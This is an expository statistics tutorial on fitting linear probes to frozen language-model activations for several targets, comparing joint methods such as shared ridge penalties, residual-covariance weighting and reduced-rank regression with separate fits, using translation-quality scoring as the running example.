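# Fitting probes for many targets jointly or separately on neural network activations

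## Probes, targets and the two ways of fitting them

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation or hidden state. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that uses such a vector to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, how relevant a document is to a search query, or how good a translation is. Training adjusts only the probe's coefficients, while the language model's weights stay frozen.

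Researchers often want to predict several properties, or targets, from the same activations. They can fit a separate probe for each target, or they can fit a single model for all the targets, so that the data on one target influence the predictions for another. The choice is statistical, and a small example shows most of what matters in making it.

*DUALVIEW* (Su, Li and Lease, 2026) predicts quality scores for texts. In one of its tasks, the texts are English-to-Russian translations, which experts have scored from 0 to 100 on each of accuracy (whether the translation keeps the meaning), fluency (whether it is good Russian) and style (whether it keeps the manner of the original). A frozen language model processes a prompt containing the translation, and its activations are averaged over all the prompt's tokens to give one vector per translation. The three scores are all predicted from this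 vector. The full system also uses a second set of activations, one for each score, which is not discussed here.

### Fitting one linear probe

For a numerical target such as fluency, a linear probe predicts

ŷ = xᵀb + a

where x is the activation, b is a vector of d coefficients and a is an intercept. Least squares chooses b and a to make the squared errors on the training texts as small as possible. For a yes-or-no label the same weighted sum goes through the logistic function, which turns it into a probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits a probe of this kind to the activation at the last token of a sentence. Graded labels allow a choice. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) predicts the proficiency level of a learner's essay in three ways with linear probes: as a number, as an ordered grade and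 as one of several classes. Numerical targets are the easiest to reason about, because least squares has an exact solution.

A good fit to the training texts is little evidence that a probe will predict well on new texts. If there are at least as many coefficients as training texts, and no text's activation is a weighted sum of the others, then some b reproduces every training score exactly. This is true even if the scores are shuffled at random. Probes are prone to this extreme overfitting because d is large. The parameter counts that Su and colleagues report imply that d ranges from about 2,560 to 8,192, depending on the language model, while one of their tasks, predicting reviewers' scores for research papers, has only 718 training papers.

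Researchers therefore judge a probe on held-out data, texts that were not used to fit it. These texts must be properly separate from the fitting data. Translations of one source sentence resemble each other, so Su and colleagues keep all of them on the same side of the split. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, do the same with documents that answer the same search query.

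The usual remedy for overfitting is a ridge penalty, a charge on the squared size of the coefficients. With X for the matrix of training activations and y for the training scores, both centred so that the intercept drops out, the probe minimises

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

and the solution is b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, where that has a unique solution, and as λ grows the coefficients move towards zero. They do not all move at the same rate. Along a direction in which the activations have singular value s, the penalty multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s²/(s² + λ). Directions in which the activations hardly vary, where the data say least about the coefficient, shrink most. Nobody knows the right λ beforehand, so researchers try a grid of values and keep the one that does best on a third set of texts, the validation data. Su and colleagues search powers of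 ten from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴, and Bernardelle and colleagues try thirteen values between 0.0001 and 100.

The standard measure of success for a numerical target is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean score. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that always predicts the mean has 0, and on held-out data a bad probe can fall below 0. Su and colleagues report a related quantity, the typical error divided by the target's standard deviation. For plain ridge probes on the averaged activation it comes to 0.892 across five tasks and eight language models, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.2. So most of the variance in these scores stays in the residuals, the part of each score that remains after the probe has made its prediction. Residuals matter again below.

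### Many targets in one matrix

Suppose there are n training texts and q targets. Stack the activations as the rows of an n by d matrix X and the scores as the rows of an n by q matrix Y. In the translation task, column 1 of Y holds the accuracy scores, column 2 the fluency scores and column 3 the style scores. All the coefficients fit into one d by q matrix B, and the predictions are

Ŷ = XB

Column j of Ŷ is X times column j of B and doesn't depend on the other columns of B, so column j of B is the probe for target j. With 2,783 training translations, three scores for each and d = 8,192, B has 24,576 coefficients, and Y has 8,349 entries from which to estimate them.

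Statisticians have studied this arrangement for decades under several names. *Multi-Target Prediction* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier, 2018) classifies the problems by the entries of Y. When no entries are missing, the problem is multivariate regression if they are real numbers and multi-label classification if they are zeros and ones. In multi-task learning, some entries may be missing, as when each pupil sits the exam at only one of several schools.

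One task in *DUALVIEW* is to predict both the fraction of tests that a program passes and its peak memory use in bytes. The sum of squared errors over the two would depend almost entirely on the memory error. Su and colleagues therefore rescale every target to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before fitting. The rescaling makes no difference to a probe with its own target and its own λ, but it can matter a great deal when targets share anything.

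Separate probes are columns of B that the researcher fits and tunes one at a time, λ included, without regard to the other targets. A joint probe is one model for all the targets, in which the fit for one target can depend on the labels of another. As Su and colleagues note, an unconstrained B amounts to a separate linear predictor for each target. Probes written as one matrix are therefore joint only if something links the columns, such as a limit on the rank of B, as in reduced-rank regression, or a penalty that pulls the columns towards one another.

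### Why another target's labels might help

Waegeman and colleagues say the main conviction in their field is that exploiting the dependencies between targets works better than fitting each target alone. The trade-off between bias and variance is the reason to expect this. A probe's coefficients can be wrong because the method systematically pushes them in some direction (bias) or because the training sample was unrepresentative (variance). With thousands of coefficients and a few hundred texts, variance is usually the bigger problem.

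Take a single coefficient, with true value β₁ for accuracy and β₂ for fluency. Suppose that separate fits estimate each of them without bias, with variance v and with independent errors. Now replace both estimates by their average. The variance falls to v/2, but for accuracy the average is off by (β₂ − β₁)/2. The expected squared error for accuracy goes from v to

v/2 + (β₁ − β₂)²/4

which is an improvement whenever (β₁ − β₂)² is less than 2v. If the true coefficients lie further apart than that, averaging makes the accuracy probe worse, an instance of what the literature calls negative transfer. Since v shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, the same two targets can be worth averaging with 700 texts and not with 17,000.

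Joint methods used in practice are subtler than averaging, but they also introduce some bias to reduce variance, on the assumption that the targets are related.

### Three meanings of "related"

The assumption that targets are related can mean three different things. Two targets may have correlated labels, as when translations with high accuracy scores tend to have high fluency scores in the data set. They may have correlated residuals, as when the probe tends to underestimate fluency on the same translations where it underestimates accuracy. Or they may have similar coefficient vectors, so that the two probes use the same directions in the activation.

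Work on multi-label classification has long distinguished two kinds of dependence between labels. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) describes unconditional dependence, which is a property of the whole data set, and conditional dependence, which holds at a single input. *Learning label-label correlations in Extreme Multi-label Classification via Label Features* (2024) illustrates conditional dependence with the search query "Jaguar". Pages about the car and pages about the animal are both plausible answers, and knowing that one is right gives information about the other that the query alone does not. Similarity between the coefficients for different targets is separate from both kinds of dependence. Rai, Kumar and Daume (2012), in *Simultaneously Leveraging Output and Task Structures for Multiple-Output Regression*, model both the relation between the functions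 that predict the targets and the conditional covariance of the targets, and observe that existing methods usually account for only one of the two.

A line of algebra connects all three. Write each target as yⱼ = xᵀbⱼ + eⱼ, where the residual eⱼ is uncorrelated with the activation, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. Then

Cov(y₁, y₂) = b₁ᵀΣb₂ + Cov(e₁, e₂)

Labels can thus be correlated because the coefficient vectors are similar, because the activations vary together along two different directions, or because the residuals are correlated. A toy version of the translation task, with only two numbers in the activation, separates these three causes. Each number and each residual has variance 1.

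| Case | Coefficients for accuracy | Coefficients for fluency | Correlation of the two activation numbers | Residual correlation | Label correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous and harsh raters | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Good translators do both well | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both scores use one direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One direction, opposite errors | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

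In the first case, some raters are generous and others harsh regardless of the text, so both scores rise or fall together. In the second, the accurate translations also happen to be fluent. The label correlation is 0.4 in both cases, but the two probes are unrelated, and averaging their coefficients would make both worse. In the third case, the probes are identical, so each fluency score is in effect a second measurement of what the accuracy probe is fitted to predict.

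In the last case, a rater who gives a point too many for accuracy takes a point off fluency, and the two sets of labels end up uncorrelated. The errors cancel when the two scores are added, so a pooled fit recovers the shared coefficients with no noise. Anyone who looked only at label correlation would miss this and fit the targets separately. The earlier calculation extends to correlated errors. When two least-squares probes use the same X, their estimation errors have the same correlation as their residuals. If that correlation is ρ, averaging helps only when (β₁ − β₂)² is less than 2v(1 − ρ). For targets with similar coefficients, a positive residual correlation makes averaging less useful, because the two sets of labels share errors.

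Labels for one target can help estimate the probe for another even when the two sets of labels are independent given the input. In the third case, the residuals are independent and the fluency labels are still informative about the accuracy probe. *Estimating Conditional Covariance between labels for Multilabel Data* (2025) proposes checking whether labels are independent given the input, and modelling them separately if they are. That is sound advice about the form of the model, but it does not settle how best to estimate the model from limited data. The value of modelling label dependence also depends on the measure of success. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) recounts a result of Dembczyński and co-workers that one can minimise the share of individual labels a classifier gets wrong without modelling label dependence. Modelling it does help when a prediction counts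 as right only if every label is right. R² for each target scores the targets one by one, so if joint fitting improves it, the improvement has to come from better estimates of B.

### Prediction and interpretation

People fit probes for two purposes. One is to get the scores. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) estimates the quality of translations from English into six Indian languages with a probe on a frozen model of 3.4 billion parameters. The probe's scores have an average rank correlation with human judgments of 0.527, compared with 0.202 for scores the same model gives when asked directly. Probes do not always do better than generated answers. Bernardelle and colleagues compare the two on judging the relevance of documents to queries, using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. For Aya-Expanse-8B the probe reaches 0.379 and the generated answers 0.241, but for Qwen2.5-7B the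 generated answers are slightly ahead, at 0.381 against 0.354. A probe fitted for its scores can be judged by its held-out accuracy alone, whatever its coefficients are.

The other purpose is to learn something about the network. Here the researcher treats column j of B as a finding, for example as the direction in the activation that carries fluency. This is a much stronger claim than that the probe predicts well, and high accuracy does not guarantee it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran a simulation in which they knew the two quantities behind every input. Linear probes on an untrained network with random weights recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. The researchers then measured the reverse, the share of the variance in the activations that the two quantities could predict. It was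 about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for a network trained to output the two quantities with a penalty on large weights, although the ordinary R² was similar for both.

Joint fitting makes it matter more whether a probe is meant to score new examples or to find a target's direction in the activation. In the second case of the table, where accurate translations are usually fluent too, the correct accuracy probe has coefficients (1, 0) and an R² of 0.5. Suppose a joint method averages the two probes and gives accuracy the coefficients (0.5, 0.5). On new translations of the same kind, the R² falls to 0.45, but in a small sample lower variance could easily make up for that loss. On a balanced test set, in which the two activation numbers vary independently, the R² falls to 0.25. The averaged probe may be good enough for scoring more translations from the same source, but it gives the wrong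 answer about which direction carries accuracy, because half of its weight is on the direction for fluency.

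## When a joint linear fit equals separate fits

A linear layer with three outputs, trained on accuracy, fluency and style at once, looks like a joint probe. Fitted by least squares, it is three separate probes stored in one matrix. The total squared error over all texts and all targets is

‖Y − XB‖² = Σⱼ ‖yⱼ − Xbⱼ‖²

where yⱼ and bⱼ are column j of Y and of B. Each term on the right contains one column of B, and no column appears in two terms, so the sum is smallest when every term is as small as it can be. Setting the derivative to zero gives XᵀXB = XᵀY and hence, if XᵀX has an inverse,

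B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Column j of the coefficient matrix B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀyⱼ, which is the separate probe for target j, so the accuracy labels have no effect on the fluency probe. If there are more coefficients than texts, many matrices B reproduce Y exactly, and the usual choice, the one with the smallest coefficients, can also be computed separately for each target. Fitting all the targets in one call still saves time, because the software factorises XᵀX once and reuses the result.

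With a ridge penalty, the joint fit still equals the separate fits if λ is one fixed number. The squared size of B is the sum of the squared sizes of its columns, so the penalised error also splits into one term per target, and B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. Eickenberg (2018), answering a user of the Python library scikit-learn in *How does multiple target Ridge Regression work in scikit learn?*, says that the fit always treats the targets separately because the problem is linear.

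Weighting or averaging the errors can still make the results differ. If the researcher multiplies the error on target j by a weight wⱼ, the joint fit still separates into one fit per target, but the effective penalty for that target becomes λ/wⱼ. If the code averages the squared error over the q targets instead of summing it, every weight is 1/q, so a λ chosen for separate probes is q times too strong.

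### Logistic and softmax outputs

For yes-or-no targets, the total loss is a sum of logistic losses, one for each target. The predicted probability for target j depends only on xᵀbⱼ, so the sum splits as before, with or without a common ridge penalty. The solution has no formula, but with the penalty the minimum is unique, and joint and separate fits both reach it if the optimiser runs long enough. Without a penalty, and with more coefficients than texts, the loss usually has no minimum. Once the coefficients separate the two classes perfectly, making them larger always lowers the loss, so the result depends on when the optimiser stops.

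A softmax is different. It turns the scores of several competing classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(xᵀbₖ) / Σₗ exp(xᵀbₗ)

Every column of B appears in the softmax denominator. Suppose a probe scores a learner's essay 2 for beginner, 1 for intermediate and 0 for advanced. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the intermediate score rises to 2, the probability of beginner falls to 0.47, although the beginner column has not changed. With three independent logistic outputs, it would have stayed at 0.88. The best coefficients for one class therefore depend on the coefficients for the others, and fitting the classes one at a time gives a different answer. But these classes are the possible values of a single target. A probe for several such targets would have one softmax for each, so each target could again be fitted separately.

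### Weighting by the residual covariance

Least squares takes no account of correlated residuals, which seems wasteful. In 1962 the econometrician Arnold Zellner proposed a way to use the correlation in what he called seemingly unrelated regressions, a set of equations that have their own coefficients and are linked only through their residuals. Let C be the q by q covariance matrix of the residuals. Generalised least squares minimises

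tr[(Y − XB) C⁻¹ (Y − XB)ᵀ]

where tr adds up the diagonal entries, one for each text. For two targets with residual variance 1 and correlation ρ, a text with errors e₁ and e₂ contributes (e₁² − 2ρe₁e₂ + e₂²)/(1 − ρ²). This contains a product of the two errors, so the loss no longer splits by target. When ρ is positive, two errors in the same direction cost less than two in opposite directions.

The solution is the same all the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives

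Xᵀ(Y − XB)C⁻¹ = 0

and multiplying both sides by C on the right leaves Xᵀ(Y − XB) = 0, which is the condition for ordinary least squares. The textbook chapter *Systems of Regression Equations* lists this among the special cases in which Zellner's method gains nothing. All it takes is that every equation has the same regressors, which for probes means the same activations, and that nothing restricts B. Stock returns are the standard example in finance. The return on every share is regressed on the return of the whole market, and the residuals of different shares are plainly correlated, yet estimating all the equations together gives the same coefficients as estimating them one by one.

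The accuracy residuals cannot improve the fluency probe. They would help only if we could use them to detect a chance correlation between the errors and the activation in this sample, and least squares has already made the residuals uncorrelated with every number in the activation.

Estimating C from the data along with B does not help either. *Robust multivariate regression controlling false discoveries for microbiome data* uses a model with normally distributed errors whose covariance matrix is unknown, and notes that the maximum-likelihood estimate of B is still the least-squares estimate, which can be found by solving q separate single-target problems.

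Residual covariance does matter for judging the uncertainty of comparisons between targets' coefficients. For example, a researcher may want to test whether accuracy and fluency have the same coefficient on one activation dimension. If both residual variances are 1 and the residuals have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between the two estimates is proportional to 2 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.8 this factor is 0.4, but treating the probes as independent would give 2, which overstates the variance fivefold.

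### Where the weights stop cancelling

Missing labels are the exception that probes are likeliest to meet. Suppose experts have scored all n translations for accuracy but only n₂ of them for fluency. Ordinary least squares still splits, with each probe using the texts that have its label. (Code that stores the labels in one complete matrix often drops every text with a gap in it, so that the accuracy probe loses data it would have had if fitted alone.) Generalised least squares now gives something new. It leaves the accuracy probe as it was and corrects the fluency probe:

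b₂ = b₂(some) + δ (b₁(all) − b₁(some))

Here "all" and "some" denote ordinary least-squares fits on all the texts and on the n₂ texts with both scores, and δ is the residual covariance divided by the residual variance of accuracy. The term in brackets measures the error that the smaller sample introduces into the accuracy probe. Since the residuals are correlated, the fluency probe probably has a similar error, and the correction removes part of it.

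If the n₂ texts are a random sample and C is known, the correction multiplies the variance of a fluency coefficient by roughly 1 − ρ²(1 − n₂/n). When a quarter of the texts have fluency scores, this factor is 0.52 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.93 for ρ = 0.3, and the latter is too small a reduction to justify much effort. If every text has both scores, the factor is 1, as in Zellner's result. This gain does not require the two probes to have similar coefficients, unlike the gain from averaging them.

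The weights also don't cancel when different targets use different activations. For example, a researcher might read accuracy from one layer and fluency from another, or use a separate prompt for each score, as the full system of Su and colleagues does. According to *Systems of Regression Equations*, the gain from joint estimation grows with the correlation between residuals and shrinks with the correlation between the sets of regressors. Probes on neighbouring layers should therefore gain little from a joint fit, since their activations tend to be similar.

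Both gains depend on a usable estimate of C. The chapter assumes more observations than regressors in every equation, but probes often have fewer texts than coefficients. An unpenalised probe then fits the training scores exactly, so its training residuals are all zero and can't be used to estimate C. Residuals from held-out texts could be used instead, but the probes would still need a penalty.

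A penalty brings in the remaining exception. If one adds the ordinary ridge penalty λ‖B‖² to Zellner's weighted loss, the condition for the minimum becomes

XᵀXB + λBC = XᵀY

and C no longer drops out. Take an activation of a single number, with XᵀX = 100, λ = 100 and ρ = 0.8, and suppose least squares gives coefficients of 1 for accuracy and 0 for fluency. Separate ridge probes have coefficients of 0.5 and 0. The weighted fit gives 0.60 and −0.24. The penalty amounts to a prior belief that both true coefficients are near zero and unrelated to each other. On that belief the large accuracy coefficient is partly luck, the same luck has pushed the fluency coefficient up, and so the true fluency coefficient is probably negative. If the two targets in fact use the same direction in the activation, this moves the fluency probe the wrong way.

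One can compute the weighted fit with two separate ridge fits. One predicts the sum of the two scores with a penalty of λ(1 + ρ), and the other predicts their difference with a penalty of λ(1 − ρ). The results are then converted back to probes for the original scores. Eickenberg similarly remarks that even a prior linking the targets needs only an adjustment before or after fitting. The sum and difference are fitted separately, but the resulting fluency probe depends on the accuracy labels, so it is a joint probe.

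### One ridge penalty for all targets

So far λ has been fixed, but in practice the researcher chooses it from the data. Choosing a single λ for all targets makes the probe joint, because the accuracy labels then affect how much the fluency coefficients are shrunk. The coupling is mild, since the targets share only λ.

How much harm it can do depends on how differently the network encodes the targets. Suppose the d numbers in the activation are uncorrelated in the training texts and each has variance 1, so that XᵀX = nI. The target also has variance 1, and R² stands for what the best linear probe would reach with unlimited data. Ridge multiplies every least-squares coefficient by k = n/(n + λ), and the expected loss of held-out R² compared with that ideal probe is

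(1 − k)²R² + k²d(1 − R²)/n

The first term is the bias from shrinking, and the second is the variance that remains. Their sum is smallest at

λ = d(1 − R²)/R²

The best penalty λ is smaller for a well-encoded target than for a poorly encoded one. With d = 100, n = 500, and one target of each kind, λ = 122 minimises their average error.

| Target | R² with unlimited data | Best λ for this target | Held-out R² with its own λ | Held-out R² with shared λ |
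|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly encoded | 0.8 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Weakly encoded | 0.1 | 900 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The shared penalty shrinks each least-squares coefficient to 80% of its value. That is too much shrinkage for the strong target, which should keep 95%, and too little for the weak one, which should keep 36%. The strong target's probe gets slightly worse, while the weak target's probe goes from predicting a little to doing worse than predicting the mean. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the activation doesn't carry the property.

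Many people share λ without deciding to. scikit-learn's *RidgeCV*, a routine that selects λ by cross-validation, uses one value for all targets unless the user sets alpha_per_target to true. Its default criterion is mean squared error, which depends on the targets' units. For the programs mentioned earlier, memory use in bytes would in effect determine λ for both targets unless the researcher rescaled the targets first. Rescaling does not prevent the problem in the table, where both targets already have variance 1.

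Tuning λ separately for each target takes little computing time, since one factorisation of X serves every λ and every target. But with few validation texts, the λ that scores best for a single target depends partly on chance, and pooling the validation errors of many targets makes the choice steadier. If the targets are about equally well encoded, sharing a λ loses almost no accuracy. For R² of 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the ideal penalties are 4d and 2.3d, which are much less than one step apart on a grid in powers of ten. If some targets are strongly encoded and others weakly, tuning each one is safer. In that case, a joint method may beat separate probes only because they were held to a common λ.

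### Getting each label right and getting all of them right

The algebra above concerns how to fit a given model. A more basic question is what to predict with unlimited data, which Dembczyński, Waegeman, Cheng and Hüllermeier worked out in 2012 for yes-or-no labels. They compared the two measures of error introduced earlier, Hamming loss (the share of individual labels that are wrong) and subset 0/1 loss (which counts a prediction as wrong unless every label is right).

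Suppose that, given the activation, a translation has a 40% chance of being neither accurate nor fluent, a 30% chance of being accurate but not fluent, and a 30% chance of being both. It is accurate with probability 0.6 and fluent with probability 0.3, so the best guess for each label separately is "accurate, not fluent". On average, that guess gets 35% of the labels wrong, and it gets both right only 30% of the time. The most likely pair is "neither accurate nor fluent", which is right 40% of the time but gets 45% of the individual labels wrong on average.

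Minimising Hamming loss requires only the probability of each label given the input, and minimising squared error requires only the conditional mean of each target. Minimising subset 0/1 loss requires the most probable combination of labels, which depends on their joint distribution. Predicting the most probable value of each label gives this same combination if the labels are independent given the input, or if one combination has a probability of at least a half. Otherwise the two predictions can differ, and with q > 3 labels, predicting the most probable combination can raise the Hamming loss above its minimum by nearly (q − 2)/(q + 2), which is two thirds for ten labels. Hüllermeier et al. (2022), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, treat Hamming and subset 0/1 loss as the extremes of a family whose intermediate members reward predicting groups of labels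 correctly.

Estimating the joint distribution of several targets doesn't require fitting their probes jointly. For example, to estimate the probability that a translation scores above 80 on all three of accuracy, fluency and style, a researcher can fit three separate probes and then estimate the covariance of their residuals on held-out texts.

With unlimited data, then, joint fitting does not improve accuracy on any target, for linear probes or for unrestricted models. The best linear coefficients for target j are Σ⁻¹Cov(x, yⱼ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, as before, and this expression does not involve any other target. Joint fitting can therefore raise R² only in finite samples, and the gain shrinks toward zero as n grows.

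The 2012 simulations are consistent with this account. The researchers trained logistic classifiers on 50 examples, each with two input numbers and up to 25 labels, flipping a tenth of the labels at random, and tested them on 10,000 examples. They compared separate classifiers with stacking, in which a second round of classifiers takes the first round's predictions for all the labels as extra inputs. When the flips were independent and all the labels had the same true decision boundary, stacking reduced the Hamming loss, and the benefit levelled off at about ten labels. When the boundaries were only similar, the benefit was smaller. When each label depended on its own pair of inputs, stacking did worse than separate classifiers.

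They also found that joint methods can do better for reasons unrelated to sharing information between labels. On a problem that no linear boundary can solve, a method that treats every combination of labels as a separate class easily beat separate linear classifiers, because it combined many linear classifiers to form non-linear boundaries. Separate non-linear classifiers also solved the problem. A joint probe with a non-linear hidden layer should likewise be compared with separate probes that are equally flexible.

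### What does link the targets

Putting several targets into one matrix, adding up their losses and giving them the same fixed penalty leaves the probes separate. Weighting by the residual covariance also does, if there is no penalty and every text has every label. The following do couple them:

- **A rank limit on B.** All the probes have to be combinations of the same r directions in the activation, so the labels for every target help to choose those directions. Reduced-rank regression works this way.
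- **A cross-target penalty.** The charge on one column of B depends on the other columns, for instance on how far each lies from their average.
- **A shared hidden layer.** Every target's errors adjust the same weights, although a layer wide enough to hold a separate solution for each target may transfer nothing between them.
- **Common tuning or stopping.** One λ, or one moment to stop training, serves all the targets. Gradient descent that starts from zero fits the high-variance directions of the activation first, so stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty, and stopping when the average validation error is lowest can leave a strong target underfitted and a weak one overfitted.

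## Reduced-rank regression step by step

Reduced-rank regression minimises the same squared error as separate least-squares probes, but with a limit on the rank of B:

minimise ‖Y − XB‖² subject to rank(B) ≤ r

The rank of B is the number of linearly independent columns it has. At r = 1, every probe is a multiple of a single coefficient vector, and at r = 2, every probe is a weighted sum of the same two vectors. Once r reaches q, the limit has no effect and the result is the same as fitting the probes separately, assuming there are fewer targets than activation dimensions, as is usually the case for probes. With three translation scores, only ranks 1 and 2 restrict the fit, while with forty targets, ranks 1 to 39 do.

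*Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices* (Bunea, She and Wegkamp, 2010) traces reduced-rank regression to work by Anderson in 1951 and credits Izenman with naming it in 1975. Neuroscientists now use it to predict the activity of neurons in one brain area from neurons in another, and *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) is a tutorial for them. The mathematics is the same when X holds a language model's activations and Y holds the targets.

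### The solution and why it works

The average of two rank-1 matrices usually has rank 2, so the permitted matrices do not form a convex set, and problems of that sort often have no exact solution method. This one does, as *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression* (2012) points out. It takes three steps:

1. Fit every target by ordinary least squares. Call the coefficients B₀ and the fitted values Ŷ = XB₀.
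2. Take the singular value decomposition of Ŷ. This writes Ŷ as a sum of terms s u vᵀ, sorted by the size of the singular value s, where u has one entry per text and v has one entry per target. Put the r leading vectors v side by side in a q by r matrix V.
3. Project the coefficients: B = B₀VVᵀ.

Each column of V is a pattern across targets, such as "all three scores go up together". The projection keeps only the part of the predictions that follows the r strongest patterns.

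In the version of the toy translation task where good translators do both things well, the accuracy probe is (1, 0), the fluency probe is (0, 1), and the two activation numbers have correlation 0.8. With plenty of data, least squares recovers both probes, so the fitted values are the two activation numbers themselves. Their strongest pattern is the sum, v = (0.71, 0.71), with variance 1.8, while the difference has variance 0.2. At r = 1 the projection keeps only the sum, and both probes become (0.5, 0.5). This is the averaged probe from the earlier example, which has the wrong direction for accuracy.

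The proof relies on a property of least squares, that the residuals are uncorrelated with every number in the activation, or Xᵀ(Y − Ŷ) = 0. For any B, split the error into two parts:

Y − XB = (Y − Ŷ) + X(B₀ − B)

When this is squared and summed, the cross term is 2 tr[(Y − Ŷ)ᵀX(B₀ − B)], which is zero by that property. Hence

‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖²

Only the distance from Ŷ to XB depends on B, and XB has rank at most r. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix to Ŷ with rank at most r is the sum of the first r terms of Ŷ's singular value decomposition, which equals ŶVVᵀ. Since XB₀ = Ŷ, setting B = B₀VVᵀ makes XB equal to this matrix and so minimizes the distance.

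Truncating B₀ itself instead of the fitted values can discard the component that accounts for the most predicted variance. In a two-dimensional example from Wu and Pillow, one component of the coefficient matrix is twice as large as the other, but the input variance is nine times as large along the smaller component. The larger component therefore accounts for 4 units of predicted variance and the smaller for 9. Reduced-rank regression keeps the smaller component, while truncating the coefficients keeps the larger one. The two methods agree when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Truncating the coefficients is especially risky for probes, since the largest least-squares coefficients often lie along directions in which the activation hardly varies, where they are mostly noise.

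### A shared projection with weights for each target

The solution factorises as B = UVᵀ, with U = B₀V. The d by r matrix U is the shared projection, which maps an activation x to r numbers, z = Uᵀx. The prediction for target j is a weighted sum of those numbers, with row j of V as the weights. If the activation moves in a direction orthogonal to every column of U, no prediction changes.

Column k of U is B₀ times column k of V. It is the ordinary least-squares probe for a combined score, Y times column k of V. So reduced-rank regression amounts to finding r combinations of the targets, fitting a least-squares probe to each, and predicting every original target from the outputs of those r probes.

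The factors are not unique. For any invertible r by r matrix L, the pair UL and V(L⁻¹)ᵀ gives the same B. Wu and Pillow choose one pair by requiring the columns of V to be orthogonal unit vectors, sorted by strength, but this is a convention. The r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of U is the same for every pair, so a researcher can interpret that space, but has no special reason to treat a single column of U as a concept in the network.

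### What the rank limit saves

U has dr entries and V has qr, but the free choice of L removes r² degrees of freedom. A matrix of rank r therefore has r(d + q − r) free parameters, while an unrestricted B has dq. With d = 50, q = 20 and r = 2, that is 136 parameters instead of 1,000.

The estimation error falls in roughly the same proportion. Suppose the residuals are independent across texts and targets, with variance σ². If we express each column of Ŷ in coordinates along d orthogonal directions, the fitted values become a d by q matrix of the true signal plus noise, with variance σ² in every entry. Least squares keeps all the noise, so the average squared error per text, summed over the targets, is σ²dq/n.

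Now rotate the rows and columns until the signal occupies only an r by r corner. If the signal is much stronger than the noise, the r leading patterns in the data lie close to the true ones. Truncation then removes the noise in the block that shares neither a row nor a column with the signal, which has (d − r)(q − r) entries. The noise in the other entries stays, and their number is

dq − (d − r)(q − r) = r(d + q − r)

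If the rank r is chosen correctly, the error is therefore about σ²r(d + q − r)/n. For n = 500 and σ² = 1, the error grows with r as follows.

| Rank allowed | Free parameters | Estimation error, summed over 20 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 136 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 325 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 600 | 1.2 |
| 20 (separate fits) | 1,000 | 2.0 |

If the true rank is 2, the joint fit has an error of 0.27 and the separate fits have an error of 2.0. Tuned ridge penalties would not close much of this gap. Suppose the activations are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the signal in each target has variance 1, so that the ideal R² is 0.5. By the formula in the previous section, the best ridge penalty reduces the error of the separate probes only to about 1.8. Compared with the ideal probe, the separate ridge probes lose about 0.045 in R² per target, and the rank-2 fit loses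 about 0.007.

The reduction in variance depends mostly on r/q, because the ratio of the two parameter counts is close to r/q when d is far larger than q. For three translation scores, a rank of 2 therefore removes at most about a third of the variance. But every signal direction that the fit leaves out adds its whole variance to the error, however many texts there are. In the example, moving from rank 2 to rank 3 adds 65 parameters, which increases the estimation error by 0.13, so a third direction is worth keeping only if its signal variance, summed over the targets, exceeds about 0.13.

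These figures are large-sample approximations for signals well above the noise. Near the threshold they are too optimistic, because a direction that barely rises above the noise is also hard to locate, so the true break-even point is somewhat higher. If there is no third direction, a rank-3 fit takes the strongest pattern in the leftover noise, which adds about 0.25 to the error. Bunea and colleagues prove that for any n, d and q, including small samples, the expected total error is at most the discarded signal plus σ²r(q + rank(X)), up to a constant factor.

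The advantage over separate fits comes from coefficients that lie close to a common low-dimensional space, so correlated targets are not enough. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) nevertheless calls treating the targets one by one "clearly sub-optimal" because it ignores probable correlations between them. If the true B has 20 directions of similar strength, a low-rank fit discards real signal. In simulations for a model with hidden variables, *Adaptive Estimation in Multivariate Response Regression with Hidden Variables* (2020) also finds that ridge regression predicts better than reduced-rank regression when the coefficients are small or moderate, and that ridge is less sensitive to the noise level.

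### More coefficients than texts

For probes, reduced-rank regression often fails at its first step, the least-squares fit. When d is at least n, that fit usually reproduces the training labels exactly, as noted earlier, so Ŷ = Y. The singular value decomposition of the fitted values is then that of the labels, and V contains the principal components of the label matrix, so the activations have no influence on which combinations of targets the procedure keeps.

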